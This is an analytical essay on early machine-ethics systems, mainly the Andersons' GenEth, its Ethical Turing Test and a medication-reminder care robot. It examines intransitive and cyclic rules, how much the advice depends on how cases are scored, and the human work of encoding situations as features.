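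The fault comes from the choice of cases. In none of the six does staying in lane conflict with preventing harm, so nothing in them required the program to limit the lane clause. It did limit the speed clause, because keeping to the speed limit conflicts with preventing harm in the hospital case. If the ethicist entered the swerving case as a seventh example, the program could fix this by adding a harm minimum of −1 to the lane clause, which would still cover the weaving driver.

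But lane and collision can also conflict, and so can collision and harm. An action can do better than, worse than or as well as its alternative on each of these three duties, which gives 27 combinations. In 12 of them, each action does better than the other on at least one duty. An advantage on any one of the three is enough to satisfy a clause, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other in all 12.

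These conflicts arise partly from how the duties divide up the problem. Drivers should stay in lane mainly because leaving it can cause collisions, which matter mainly because they hurt people. When staying in lane, avoiding collisions and preventing harm are treated as separate duties, the first two can override the third, even though they matter mainly as ways to prevent harm. Dennis and Fisher noticed something similar in a program for unmanned aircraft, which treated colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate features although both concern safety.

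The Andersons acknowledge that a rule from so few cases covers neither everything an assisted-driving system might do nor every interaction between the behaviors it includes, and they expect more cases to refine it. They also use a simple example to explain why verdicts on untested cases are provisional. A program that learns about a single duty from one case with a differential of 2 and that case's negative raises the minimum from −2 to −1 and stops. The resulting rule correctly accepts a differential of 1, but it also accepts 0, so two equally good actions each count as preferable to the other. Entering a tie as a negative case raises the minimum to 1 and removes the error.

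This is a fair caveat, and the lane clause needs only one more case, but someone still has to think of it. GenEth helped somewhat, since it could prompt for cases with combinations of duties that its rule did not yet include. It also checked new cases against old ones for contradictions, but the Andersons do not describe it comparing clauses with each other. That would be easy to add, since a program can check, for any two clauses, whether some set of differentials satisfies one while its reverse satisfies the other.

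The caveat is harder to reconcile with another of the Andersons' claims, that a principle can define a transitive relation, which a machine can use to sort its possible actions from best to worst. The driving rule is not transitive. Suppose a car has three options that differ only on lane and harm:

| Option | Lane | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going and hit the person | 1 | −1 |
| Swerve, with nobody hurt | −1 | 2 |
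| Brake hard in lane, with a minor injury | 1 | 1 |

The lane clause makes hitting the person preferable to swerving, and the harm clause makes swerving preferable to braking. But no clause makes hitting the person preferable to braking. A program that sorted these options with the rule could order them differently depending on which pair it compared first.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons tested GenEth's rules with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the Andersons' version, ethicists answered the same questions as the program. The program passed if "a significant number" of its answers matched theirs, but the Andersons did not say how many that was.

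The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, asking them to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a separate rule for each domain. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, took the test. They agreed with the program on 28, 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, for a total of 123 of 140 answers (88 percent).

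The score of 28 came from the project's own ethicist. The Andersons found her complete agreement reassuring on the questions that were not training cases, but it is weak evidence that anyone else would accept the rules. Without her answers, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85 percent.

Guessing is unlikely to explain these results. If each question had two options, as the dilemmas did, random answers would match an ethicist's on about 14 of the 28 questions. The lowest score was 21, and random answers would score at least 21 about once in 160 attempts.

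A better standard is how often the ethicists agreed with each other. The Andersons report that the ethicists disagreed with the program 17 times, spread over 11 questions, and that the majority sided with the program on every question. There were five ethicists, so five of those questions must have had one dissenter and six must have had two.

| Questions | All five ethicists | Without the project's ethicist |
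|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 to 0 for the program | 4 to 0 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 6 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 2 |

Again assuming two options per question, pairs of the four outside ethicists agreed with each other 77 percent of the time on average. The program agreed with them 85 percent of the time, so its answers were at least as typical of the group as an average member's. This is the most favorable reading of the test, and it is a respectable result for such simple rules.

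The table gives less support to the Andersons' conclusion that majority agreement on all 28 questions shows a consensus among these ethicists. Six of the majorities are three to two and disappear without the vote of the project's ethicist. Even with her vote, they are a narrow basis for a consensus. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) reprinted the same six driving cases and five clauses and repeated that machines should not make decisions without a consensus of ethicists. If a three-to-two vote does not count as consensus, that restriction would exclude about a fifth of the test questions.

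A second problem is that 17 of the 28 questions were training cases. GenEth's rules fit their training cases by design, so the program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had received. An outside ethicist who agreed with it on these questions was therefore confirming the original verdicts. That is useful, because the Andersons do not describe how anyone had established a consensus on those verdicts beforehand. But only the other 11 questions tested whether the rules extend correctly to new cases.

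Two of the eight driving questions were new. One was about a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit, and the other about a driver who brakes for a bale of hay, with no mention of a vehicle behind. Both are milder versions of training cases. Neither puts two duties in conflict in a new way, so neither could have revealed the conflict between the lane and harm clauses.

The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features. That would help if the ethicists had misread some of the situations, and it would test more directly how the rule weighs the features. But it would also hide real disagreements with the program that arise when an ethicist sees different features in a story than the project's ethicist did.

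Few builders of ethical machines have tested them. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reviews work that formally evaluated such machines, including the Ethical Turing Test and a project that used model checking, which systematically examines the states a program can reach. Ethicists in the Ethical Turing Test can judge whether a verdict is acceptable, but model checking is much more likely to find two clauses that contradict each other.

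### Whether people agree more about machines

In the first published check by outside ethicists, the domain with the most disagreement was the one in which a health care worker decides whether to ask a patient to reconsider refusing treatment. This is the MedEthEx dilemma, where the team had longest assumed that ethicists agreed.

The Andersons interpreted the result differently. They said the treatment dilemma is too ethically sensitive to expect an autonomous system to handle, and that the consensus was particularly clear in the three domains better suited to machines. This fits the paper's broader claim that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

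The claim is somewhat plausible. A reminder robot has no career, family or religious convictions to weigh against its patient's interests, so ethicists can agree about the robot even if they disagree about how much people may put themselves first. Designers can also limit a machine to simple tasks, whereas a doctor has to deal with whatever happens.

The test gives the claim only weak support, because the domains differed in more than the agent. Deciding whether to ask a seriously ill patient to reconsider is harder than deciding whether to stop a driver from weaving, whoever makes the decision. A better test would change only the agent. For example, researchers could ask some ethicists about a nurse who urges the patient to reconsider and others about a robot that does the same. If the Andersons are right, the ethicists should disagree less about the robot.

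Machines can also face dilemmas on which people disagree. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth, which relies on experts, with the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that collects the public's answers to dilemmas and lets people design their own. It reports that opinions on such dilemmas vary, and that some people have suggested settling them at random. None of the driving cases used to train GenEth involves choosing which of two people a car should hit, so they avoid this difficulty. If the Andersons' claim is true, it is probably true of routine decisions, which are most of the decisions a car or a care robot makes.

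Hooker and Kim doubt that agreement among ethicists would be enough, even where it exists. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs, not whether their intuitions about cases are sound. The review therefore doesn't refute the Andersons' earlier argument that long and deep thought about ethics produces real expertise.

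Hooker and Kim also find it inconsistent to base machine ethics on human intuition when people want autonomous vehicles partly because human error causes accidents. This objection is less convincing, because a driver who brakes too late has usually made a mistake of attention or skill, and an ethicist considering the same situation at a desk does not face that risk. She can still overlook a conflict between duties, as the six driving cases show, but she can correct the rule once someone points it out.

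## How a learned principle chose a care robot's next action

EthEl used its principle only to decide what to do about a patient's medication. The Andersons then built a robot that used a principle to choose among all its possible actions, including charging its own battery. They call this approach case-supported principle-based behavior. At every step, the robot ranks its available actions by ethical preference and performs the highest-ranked one.

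Anderson and Anderson wanted ethics to guide a robot's whole choice of action because they think even basic choices have an ethical side. For instance, a robot that stays fully on when it could be in sleep mode uses more energy and wears out sooner. The usual alternative is to let a robot choose its actions on other grounds and use ethics only to block the bad ones.

### From sensors to an action

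Anderson and colleagues described a simulated version of the robot and a physical version that ran on Nao in 2018. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) reproduces the robot's duties, sample scores and full decision principle, so readers can check the robot's choices by hand.

The robot repeated a cycle of four steps:

1. It reduced its sensor readings and the information people had entered to ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two were about the battery (whether it was low and whether it was full) and three about medication (whether a reminder was due, whether the robot had given it and whether the patient had refused). The other five recorded whether he had been still for a long time, whether the robot had engaged him, whether he was failing to interact with it, whether it had warned him and whether he had ignored the warning.
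2. A decision tree converted the perceptions into a table that scored each action on each duty, from −2 (much violated) to 2 (much satisfied).
3. A sorting routine put the actions in order, using the decision principle to compare them two at a time.
4. The robot carried out the first action on the list.

The robot could take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient to take a medication and bring it to him, engage a patient who had not moved for some time, warn a patient who refused or did not respond that it would notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position where it waited for tasks ("seek task"). Its seven duties were to honor commitments, stay ready for work, minimize harm to the patient, maximize good to him, minimize non-interaction, respect his autonomy and prevent persistent immobility.

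*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, includes a diagram showing two more programs between the chosen action and the robot's motors. Playful turned the action into behavior, and NAOqi, Nao's own software, operated the hardware. The principle selected only the goal. Anderson and Anderson assume that the smaller steps towards a goal are not ethically significant in themselves, so the principle does not affect, for example, how the robot words a reminder when the patient has visitors.

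### A patient who has refused his medication

In the main published example, it is time for a medication, the robot has reminded the patient, he has refused, and the battery is full. The decision tree produced these scores:

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
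| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

All six actions score 0 on the other two duties. A positive harm score means that the action satisfies the duty to minimize harm.

The principle had ten clauses, each a list of minimum duty differentials as in GenEth's other rules. These four matter most here:

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
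|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | any | 1 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient. The comparisons between neighbors in the final order are:

1. Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is a point better. Clause 5 puts warning first.
2. Notifying is 2 points better than seeking a task on harm, 1 point better on readiness, and 2 points worse on both good and autonomy. Clause 7 allows this, so notifying comes second.
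3. Seeking a task is 2 points better than charging on good and 2 worse on readiness, which satisfies clause 4.
4. Charging is 2 points better than engaging on readiness, which satisfies clause 5.
5. Engaging is a point better than reminding on commitments, which also satisfies clause 5.

In each of the 15 possible pairs of actions, the clauses favor exactly one action, so any sorting method would produce the same order.

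The slides by Anderson and colleagues contain a table for another moment, presumably when a reminder has just come due. Reminding scores 1 for honoring commitments, and every other action scores −1. Under the ten published clauses, reminding ranks first and notifying last. Once the patient has refused, notifying ranks second under the same clauses, because the tree now gives it a point for preventing harm.

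Much of the ethical judgment therefore lies in how the tree scores each action. If the patient ignores the warning, for example, the principle will still rank warning above notifying until the tree changes their scores. If the tree then gives warning a score of −1 for harm, clause 7 ranks notifying first.

None of the ten perceptions records how dangerous it is to miss the medication. The earlier system, EthEl, got that information from the doctor and waited longer when a missed dose was less dangerous. With only these perceptions as input, the tree must give the same scores whether the patient refuses a vitamin or a heart drug, unless the overseer leaves the vitamin off the schedule.

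The principle also treats autonomy differently from MedEthEx, where a fully autonomous refusal outweighed any harm. In the new principle, only preventing immobility can justify an action that does worse on harm. Under clause 7, an action that does one point better on harm is preferred despite any loss of autonomy, provided it is not too much worse on commitments, good or immobility. The robot would therefore warn the religious patient from MedEthEx's training cases even if leaving him alone scored 2 for autonomy. This is easier to defend for a robot that can only warn a patient or notify an overseer, because the overseer can still accept the patient's decision.

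### When a ranking has no top

A sorting routine saves time by skipping comparisons. If A is better than B and B is better than C, it can place A above C without comparing them. This works only if the preferences contain no cycles, such as C also being better than A. Mutual preferences are a problem too, because a routine that checks only whether A is preferable to B will miss that B is also preferable to A.

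Anderson and Anderson state that a principle defines a transitive relation but do not prove it, and GenEth's driving rule had already violated transitivity. They also expected ties. In their *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the principle sorts actions into groups of equal preference, and the robot may choose any action from the best group. Liao and colleagues extend this to mutual preference. If one clause of the principle favors one action and another clause favors the other, neither action is ethically preferable.

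A mutual preference occurs in their second example. The robot perceives its battery as both low and fully charged, but also as abnormal. Liao and colleagues added rules that resolve the contradiction by accepting "low" and rejecting "fully charged". The version described in 2018 could not detect the conflict.

With a low battery, charging scores 2 for readiness and −1 for good, while seeking a task scores −1 and 1. Charging is therefore 3 points better on readiness and 2 worse on good, which satisfies clause 9. But seeking a task is 3 points worse on readiness and 2 better on good, which satisfies clause 4. Liao and colleagues overlook this when they say that the same comparisons hold as in the first example. The oversight doesn't affect the outcome, because warning still ranks first. If charging and seeking a task were the two best options, however, the principle would allow the robot to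 seek a task instead of charging its low battery.

The tie depends on one point in the table. If seeking a task scored −2 for readiness, as reminding and engaging do in the same situation, only clause 9 would apply and the robot would charge.

Calling mutual preferences ties does not help with cycles, and the published clauses permit one. Suppose that the robot could also wait where it is, and that its options differ only on two duties:

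| Option | Readiness | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Seek task | −2 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Charge | 2 | −1 |

Clause 4 makes seeking a task preferable to waiting, and waiting preferable to charging. Clause 9 makes charging preferable to seeking a task. No clause supports the reverse of these preferences, so every option is strictly worse than one of the others. The robot's choice would depend on the order in which the routine compared the options.

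Waiting in place was not one of the six actions, and neither the refusal table nor the reminder table contains a cycle, so the actual robot may never have encountered one. Its designers could have checked by writing a program to generate the table for every combination of the ten yes-or-no perceptions and test each set of three actions for a cycle. There are only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, many of them impossible, so the program would finish almost instantly.

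### Tracing a choice to a clause and a case

According to Anderson and Anderson, a program can find the clauses that ranked an action first and trace each clause to the cases from which it was learned. The robot can then defend its choice by analogy with a case on which ethicists agree. GenEth already kept part of the necessary record, since its database linked each training case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfied.

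Liao and colleagues say that the robot could not yet explain its actions because the relations between perceptions, scores, clauses and cases were only implicit in the program. They made some of these relations explicit using formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which a conclusion is accepted if its supporting argument withstands every counterargument.

In the refusal example, their method constructs an argument for each action that satisfies at least one duty. Reminding and engaging satisfy none, so they are left out. The method adds an attack wherever a clause makes one action preferable to another. Of the six resulting attacks, three defeat charging, two defeat seeking a task and one defeats notifying. Warning is the justified action because nothing attacks it.

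Clause 7 can then explain why the robot did not charge. Warning the patient helps prevent harm, and this outweighs the loss of readiness and the violation of his autonomy. Both actions score −1 for good, so this duty does not affect the explanation.

This is a reason that a critic can dispute, but it is incomplete because it does not explain why charging was scored as harmful to the patient. That score comes from the decision tree, and a full explanation would have to include the refused medication. Liao and colleagues left linking clauses to cases for later work, so the explanation also does not trace the decision back to any ethicist's judgment.

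They chose this form of explanation partly because an earlier study of expert systems had found that justifications were the most effective kind for changing users' attitudes. That effect is useful when the advice is good, but it could make a user accept a mistake more readily when the scores are wrong.

### What people supplied and what the robot sensed

The robot used its battery level, the movement it detected, spoken replies, camera images and an overseer's information about the patient. The team connected the decision program to Berenz's robot software so that the robot could reconsider its choice about ten times a second. This let it interrupt a task when something more important came up.

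The project's ethicist supplied most of the content. She used GenEth to develop the seven duties and the principle, and provided the examples from which the decision tree learned to score actions. GenEth adds a clause only to cover a case that the existing clauses miss, so the principle's ten clauses imply at least ten judged cases.

The simulated and physical versions are good evidence that such a cycle can control a robot, but ethicists would have to judge the robot's choices separately. The 2014 Ethical Turing Test covered four other principles. A test of this robot would need two parts, because ethicists who see only the scores can check the ranking but not the decision tree. Showing them the situations themselves, such as a patient who has just refused a particular drug, would test the tree and the principle together.

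### Ranking actions or blocking them

Suppose a patient has not moved for a long time while the robot charges in a corner. Charging is harmless in itself, so a component that only blocks bad actions might not stop it. A robot that ranks its possible actions can leave the charger to engage the patient. If engaging him scores 1 for preventing immobility and charging scores −1, the principle's first clause favors engaging him unless that scores much worse on honoring commitments or doing good.

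The Andersons' main argument for ranking actions is that ethical behavior includes bringing about good outcomes as well as avoiding bad acts. They also object that designers usually choose prohibitions in advance and ad hoc, which often restricts a robot more than necessary.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) gives the example of Mohammed, a care home resident who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. It argues that a robot should consider the implications of such a request and disobey if they are bad enough. Fetching medication, wallets or medical records could raise similar problems, which also affect staff and visitors. When the robot refuses, it should explain why and, if possible, suggest another solution.

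Refusal is a natural response here because someone else has already proposed the action. A robot that ranks actions could refuse only if its designers had included both fetching and refusing among its actions and scored them on suitable duties. To suggest an alternative, a robot must find a better action as well as reject the proposed one.

Blocking still has an advantage despite the Andersons' argument, because designers can check a prohibition by itself. If a robot must never show one resident another's medical records, they do not need to know how this compares with charging the battery. A ranking is harder to check because its result depends on 42 scores and on how the clauses interact, as the tie between charging and seeking a task shows.

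The other advantage of a prohibition is that it can reject every available action. A ranking always puts some action first, so the robot may have only bad options to choose from unless its designers include a safe way to do nothing. Warning the refusing patient violates two duties but still ranks first. That seems right in his case, but the method would also select the least bad action when the robot ought to stop and call for help.

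A robot could combine the two designs by first removing actions that violate a short list of firm prohibitions and then ranking the rest. A short list would impose few of the unnecessary restrictions the Andersons complain about, and the ranking would still lead the robot to help actively, as they argue it should.

Anderson, Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent*, hold the human designers responsible for a robot's actions, even if it follows ethical principles. When a robot ranks its possible actions, the designers' scores and clauses also determine when it fails to help, so their responsibility extends to its omissions.

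### Later robots

Anderson and Anderson's website lists later projects on explanation, the use of public opinion in policy decisions, and computational ethics in general, but no newer robot.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* describes a related design by other researchers. At every step, an ethical layer suggests actions to a simulated care robot, based on character traits and on what the robot has learned from moral exemplars. If the resident postpones a reminder, the robot waits three steps before following up. After three follow-ups, it also considers recording or reporting the problem. When the layer suggests several actions, the resident's instructions take priority. This fixed rule avoids some arbitrary choices between equally good actions, but it settles in advance a conflict that the Andersons wanted a principle to decide. Two ethicists commented on the robot's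 behavior.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) is closer to the Andersons' view of ethics as a way of setting priorities. It treats users' ethical preferences as soft constraints, which influence the robot's choice without forbidding any task. Each user has a profile that ranks considerations separately for each context. One imaginary user, Alice, ranks people with health conditions at 5 and anyone accompanying a small child at 4.

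The framework requires these rankings to be partial orders, so a user's priorities cannot form a cycle, although some may remain unranked. The Andersons' principle is not guaranteed to avoid cycles, because GenEth learned it from separate comparisons between two actions. Its advantage is that those comparisons came from an ethicist's judgments about which action was right, while Alice's profile records only her preferences.

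## The human work of turning situations into features

Before a robot can use Alice's profile, someone has to find out what matters to her and record it as rankings. Every program from Truth-Teller onwards depended on similar work. The need for this work limits programs, a problem computer scientists call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

AI researchers first ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck with expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules, to do jobs such as diagnosing infections. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring this knowledge among the important technical problems in designing them. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, explains that builders have to interview or test experts to work out a compact account of what they know, and that some tasks have no experts to ask. Tom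 Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition* gives the bottleneck as the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous. Many of them worked, but businesses preferred relational databases, which only store tables of facts and are far easier to build and maintain.

An ethics program needs people to supply verdicts, rules or precedents while it is being built. Each time it is used, someone usually also has to describe the new situation in the program's terms.

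### What people did before each program ran

| Program | What people did | Something the encoding left out |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Listed the actors, relationships, actions and reasons in each dilemma | Ways the facts could change, such as a colleague supervising Victor |
| SIROCCO | Rewrote past cases and new dilemmas as sequences of events | Anything missing from the Board's statement of facts |
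| MoralDM | Simplified the wording, chose among possible meanings, listed protected values and encoded eight scenarios by hand | Protected values not on the list, such as Israeli land for Israelis |
| MedEthEx | Defined the scores, judged four cases and answered questions about each new patient | Promises to the patient and earlier attempts to persuade him |
| EthEl | Estimated the harm, the benefit and their timing for each medication | The patient's reasons for refusing |
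| GenEth | Supplied cases, verdicts, features and scores | Any feature that the ethicist had not yet needed to tell two cases apart |
| Care robot | Supplied judged cases and examples of how to score actions | How dangerous it is to miss a dose |

Anderson and colleagues explain MedEthEx's scores in detail, but they do not report how long the scoring took or whether two people would score the same patient's case alike. The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller's texts and took GenEth's Ethical Turing Test judged the programs' output and were not asked to encode a case.

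McLaren and Ashley took more precautions with SIROCCO. According to *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, they built a web tool to help people enter cases consistently, and they tested how much small changes in a case's description affected the first stage of retrieval. Both steps were sensible, because people can describe the same case differently. In the hazardous waste case, one encoder might write that Engineer B learned of a danger and another that he only heard a suspicion, and the program might then match the case with different precedents.

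The amount of work was also a problem. NSPE now has more than 650 opinions. Assuming four hours to encode each one, the whole archive would take more than 2,600 hours, or more than 65 weeks of full-time work. An engineer with a new dilemma would still have to encode it before SIROCCO could suggest anything. NSPE's database lets engineers search the opinions by subject, keyword, year or section of the code. The precedents they find may be less relevant, but they can start at once. Tom Gruber sees much the same advantage in relational databases.

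### How much depends on the scores

MedEthEx's rule is so short that one can work out exactly how much its advice depends on the person who scores the case. In one example, a patient refuses safe surgery to remove a growth from his face. No harm is at stake, so only the benefit and his autonomy matter. The differentials below are for trying again to change his mind, and are listed in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

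| How the doctor sees the case | Differentials | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit, refusal not fully autonomous | 0, 2, −2 | Accept |
| Large benefit, refusal not fully autonomous | 0, 4, −2 | Try again |
| Large benefit, refusal fully autonomous | 0, 4, −3 | Accept |

The second row shows the team's own scores. A colleague of the doctor might expect a smaller improvement, since a man who has lived as an outcast for years will not automatically gain friends and a career. Another might think his resignation is a settled attitude he is entitled to, not depression. Neither colleague disputes the rule, but both would get the opposite advice from it.

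Repeating this check across all 18 cases gives 33 ways to change one judgment by one step: 12 for harm, 12 for benefit and nine for autonomy. Ten of these changes reverse the advice. Seven of them are changes in autonomy. Two are changes from no harm to some harm, while changing "some harm" to "severe harm" never reverses the advice. The remaining one is the change in benefit shown above.

Suppose two nurses always agree about harm and benefit but disagree about autonomy for one patient in five. If every combination of harm and benefit is equally common, the rule will give them different advice for about 16 percent of their patients, however good it is.

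Autonomy is also the hardest judgment to separate from the final answer. A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation sufficiently and is sufficiently free of pressure, pain and fear. "Sufficiently" presumably means enough for the doctor to respect his decision, but whether the doctor should respect it is what the program was supposed to determine. The person who scores the case therefore makes most of the hard moral judgment before the program starts.

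The rule can still help a nurse who is sure that her patient is depressed but does not know whether this justifies pressing him about an operation he could survive without. But Anderson and Anderson warned that people do not become experts in ethics just by making ethical decisions every day, because expertise takes much study and experience. It is therefore odd that MedEthEx based its rule on an ethicist's verdicts but left the judgment that most often decides the advice to the doctor or nurse who answered the program's questions.

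### Effort, tailoring and relevance

Encoding situations as features raises separate problems of effort, tailoring and relevance, and solving one may not help with the others. Effort is the simplest problem, because more staff, better tools or a narrower domain will reduce it.

Tailoring means encoding a case to suit the answer one wants. The MoralDM group used an existing language system partly to prevent this, but lost much of the protection by encoding scenarios by hand. In MedEthEx, both the builders and the user can tailor a case. A doctor using the program cannot declare the convenient duty the weightiest, as Ross's theory might let her, but she can change the scores. If she wants to challenge a patient's refusal, she can judge it not fully autonomous, which is enough in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit.

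At least she then makes a claim about the patient that a colleague can check by talking to him. A claim that one duty feels weightier than another is much harder to check. Researchers can also guard against tailoring by giving the stories to encoders who don't know the expected answers, though this takes more effort.

On their website, Anderson and Anderson describe working out the relevant features from cases on which people already agree. The ethicist therefore knows the answers when she picks out the features, but a user has to decide which facts are relevant in a case that nobody has judged yet. If the case depends on something new, such as the doctor's promise not to mention the antibiotic again, MedEthEx's interface has no question about it, so a user who answers every question correctly can still get bad advice.

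McLaren described the difficulty as a gap between concrete facts and "open-textured" principles, whose terms have no definition that settles every case in advance. "Harm" and "fully autonomous" are open-textured too, so the gap remains when a program uses scored features instead of principles. McLaren's solution was to collect instances. The Andersons could have done the same for their scores by publishing several example patients for each level of each duty. Nurses who disagreed about a new patient could then have compared him with the examples.

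People learn to recognize relevant facts partly through practice. *Introduction*, a paper on teaching ethics with cases, describes a teacher who asks students to tell stories from the clinic and then reflect on their moral content. The philosopher Ruth Macklin also uses cases from students' recent experience on the wards. A student telling such a story must decide what to include, whereas a user of MedEthEx starts with questions someone else has chosen.

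### Features that change sides

Philosophers called particularists argue that the same feature can be a reason for an action in one case, irrelevant in another, and a reason against the action in a third. That would make a list of relevant features less useful, because a feature would not always count in the same direction. The best-known particularist is Jonathan Dancy, whose suggestion about neural networks Guarini tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes the broader claim, that the relevant considerations cannot be codified, as a prominent position.

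For example, when the program Jeremy evaluated the office joke, it counted the amusement of three colleagues in favor of telling it. That seems right if they laugh because the joke is clever. But if they laugh because they enjoy seeing the fourth colleague humiliated, their pleasure seems to make the joke worse.

MedEthEx cannot represent such a reversal, because its clauses contain only minimums.

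A follower of Ross could reply that the colleagues' pleasure still counts in favor of the joke, but their cruelty counts more heavily against it. If pleasure always counts in favor, however, then given two equally cruel groups, telling the joke is slightly less bad in the group that enjoys it more. Many people would say it is worse there. The follower of Ross can answer that people who enjoy a humiliation more are crueler, so the two groups were not equally cruel. Further examples seem unlikely to settle the matter.

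Another reply is to divide the feature. An ethicist could replace "pleasure" with "pleasure not taken in anyone's suffering". GenEth encouraged this sort of repair when two cases with the same scores had opposite verdicts. A particularist will object that there are always more exceptions, such as a thief's enjoyment of a stolen painting, and that a feature with enough exceptions built in merely describes one case. This objection is serious for a general theory of ethics but weaker against a program for a single dilemma, where an ethicist may be able to deal with every exception that comes up in practice.

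Programs can also allow reversals. A decision tree could first check whether the colleagues are being cruel, and then treat their pleasure differently on each branch. But such a program needs many more examples. MedEthEx was built on the assumption that each duty always counts in the same direction, so its four training answers left only three possible sets of answers to the 18 cases. Without that assumption, they would have left 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384. The Andersons' program could learn from so few cases only because its design treated particularism as false for its dilemma. That seems reasonable for harm and benefit to a patient, but risky to extend to every duty in every domain.

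Truth-Teller did not need to assume that a reason always favors the same kind of action. A person decided in each case which action a reason supported, so financial gain could be a reason for silence in one dilemma and for honesty in another.

### From sensor readings to facts

A robot often has to find the features of a situation without a person to describe it. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a perfect program for ethical reasoning would not by itself make a robot behave ethically. The robot would still have to turn what it perceives into facts the program can use, and mistakes in doing so could lead to unethical behavior.

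Briggs imagines a robot in a room with several towers of colored soda cans. Its operator owns every tower except the red one, and its only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower its operator doesn't own. The robot correctly refuses an order to knock down the red tower. But if the operator steers it in front of that tower and then tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because nobody has given it a rule about what going straight will do.

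A programmer can add that rule, but will then need more rules for when a red tower is hidden behind another tower or stands next to one that could topple onto it. This is an example of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without checking all of them. A robot may break its rule if it checks too few consequences, or never act if it checks too many.

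The operator can also lie. He might say the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. If the robot trusts its sensor instead, he can say that the owner has given him the tower. If the robot stops believing anyone who gives a forbidden order, it becomes useless to an honest person who has confused two towers. Briggs concludes that robots have to infer what people believe and intend. He suggests that the robot could start by pointing out that going straight will knock down the red tower, since an honest operator would probably withdraw the order.

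The Andersons' medication robot had a similar problem, because a patient could say "OK" and throw the pill away. Briggs mentions related research on how doctors judge whether patients who ask for painkillers are deceiving them.

His example is simpler than a care home in one respect, because the color and ownership of a tower are fairly plain facts. A care robot's camera might show that a patient has not moved for an hour, but it takes medical knowledge to tell whether he is asleep or has had a stroke. The robot's microphone might pick up the word "no", but deciding whether his "no" is fully autonomous requires the same judgment that mattered most in MedEthEx. The Andersons' later care robot did not attempt this judgment, since none of its perceptions concerned the patient's reasons.

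Briggs also discusses a partial safeguard proposed by the roboticist Ron Arkin. When a robot detects that it has acted wrongly, it increases a "guilt" counter and behaves more cautiously from then on, even if it can't identify which fact it got wrong. This makes sense for a military robot, which can be cautious by holding its fire. It is less clear what a medication robot should do, because giving either fewer or more reminders can be a mistake.

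### Language models as encoders

Some researchers tried early on to collect moral knowledge from text instead of experts. According to CogSci Summaries, a website with notes on research papers, the GENTA system searched the web for opinions, usual behavior, common consequences and exceptions. It did this by counting ethically relevant words and phrases that appeared near each other.

Language models can work with whole documents. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) used them to find recurring types of misconduct in 387 disciplinary cases against engineers in Quebec. Finding common themes is easier than encoding each case, because the themes may still be right even if the model misreads a few cases.

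ProEthica, the system that retrieves engineering precedents, is closer to an automated version of SIROCCO's encoding. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, explains that its retrieval method is meant to address two known weaknesses of language models, invented content and inconsistent output. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, show how the system handles an NSPE opinion about the use of AI in engineering. The model works in three passes:

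1. It extracts 49 items about roles, circumstances and resources.
2. It extracts 74 items about principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities.
3. It extracts 10 events and actions, along with 18 relations among the items.

The items add up to 133, although Rauch and Weber give a total of 134. A person reviews the results of each pass. In this example, the reviewer changes five definitions and one causal chain and approves three new classes of item.

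That is much less work than writing everything by hand, but Rauch and Weber do not report how many of the extracted items were correct or whether a second reviewer would have made the same changes. A reviewer may find it easier to correct a bad item than to notice a missing one.

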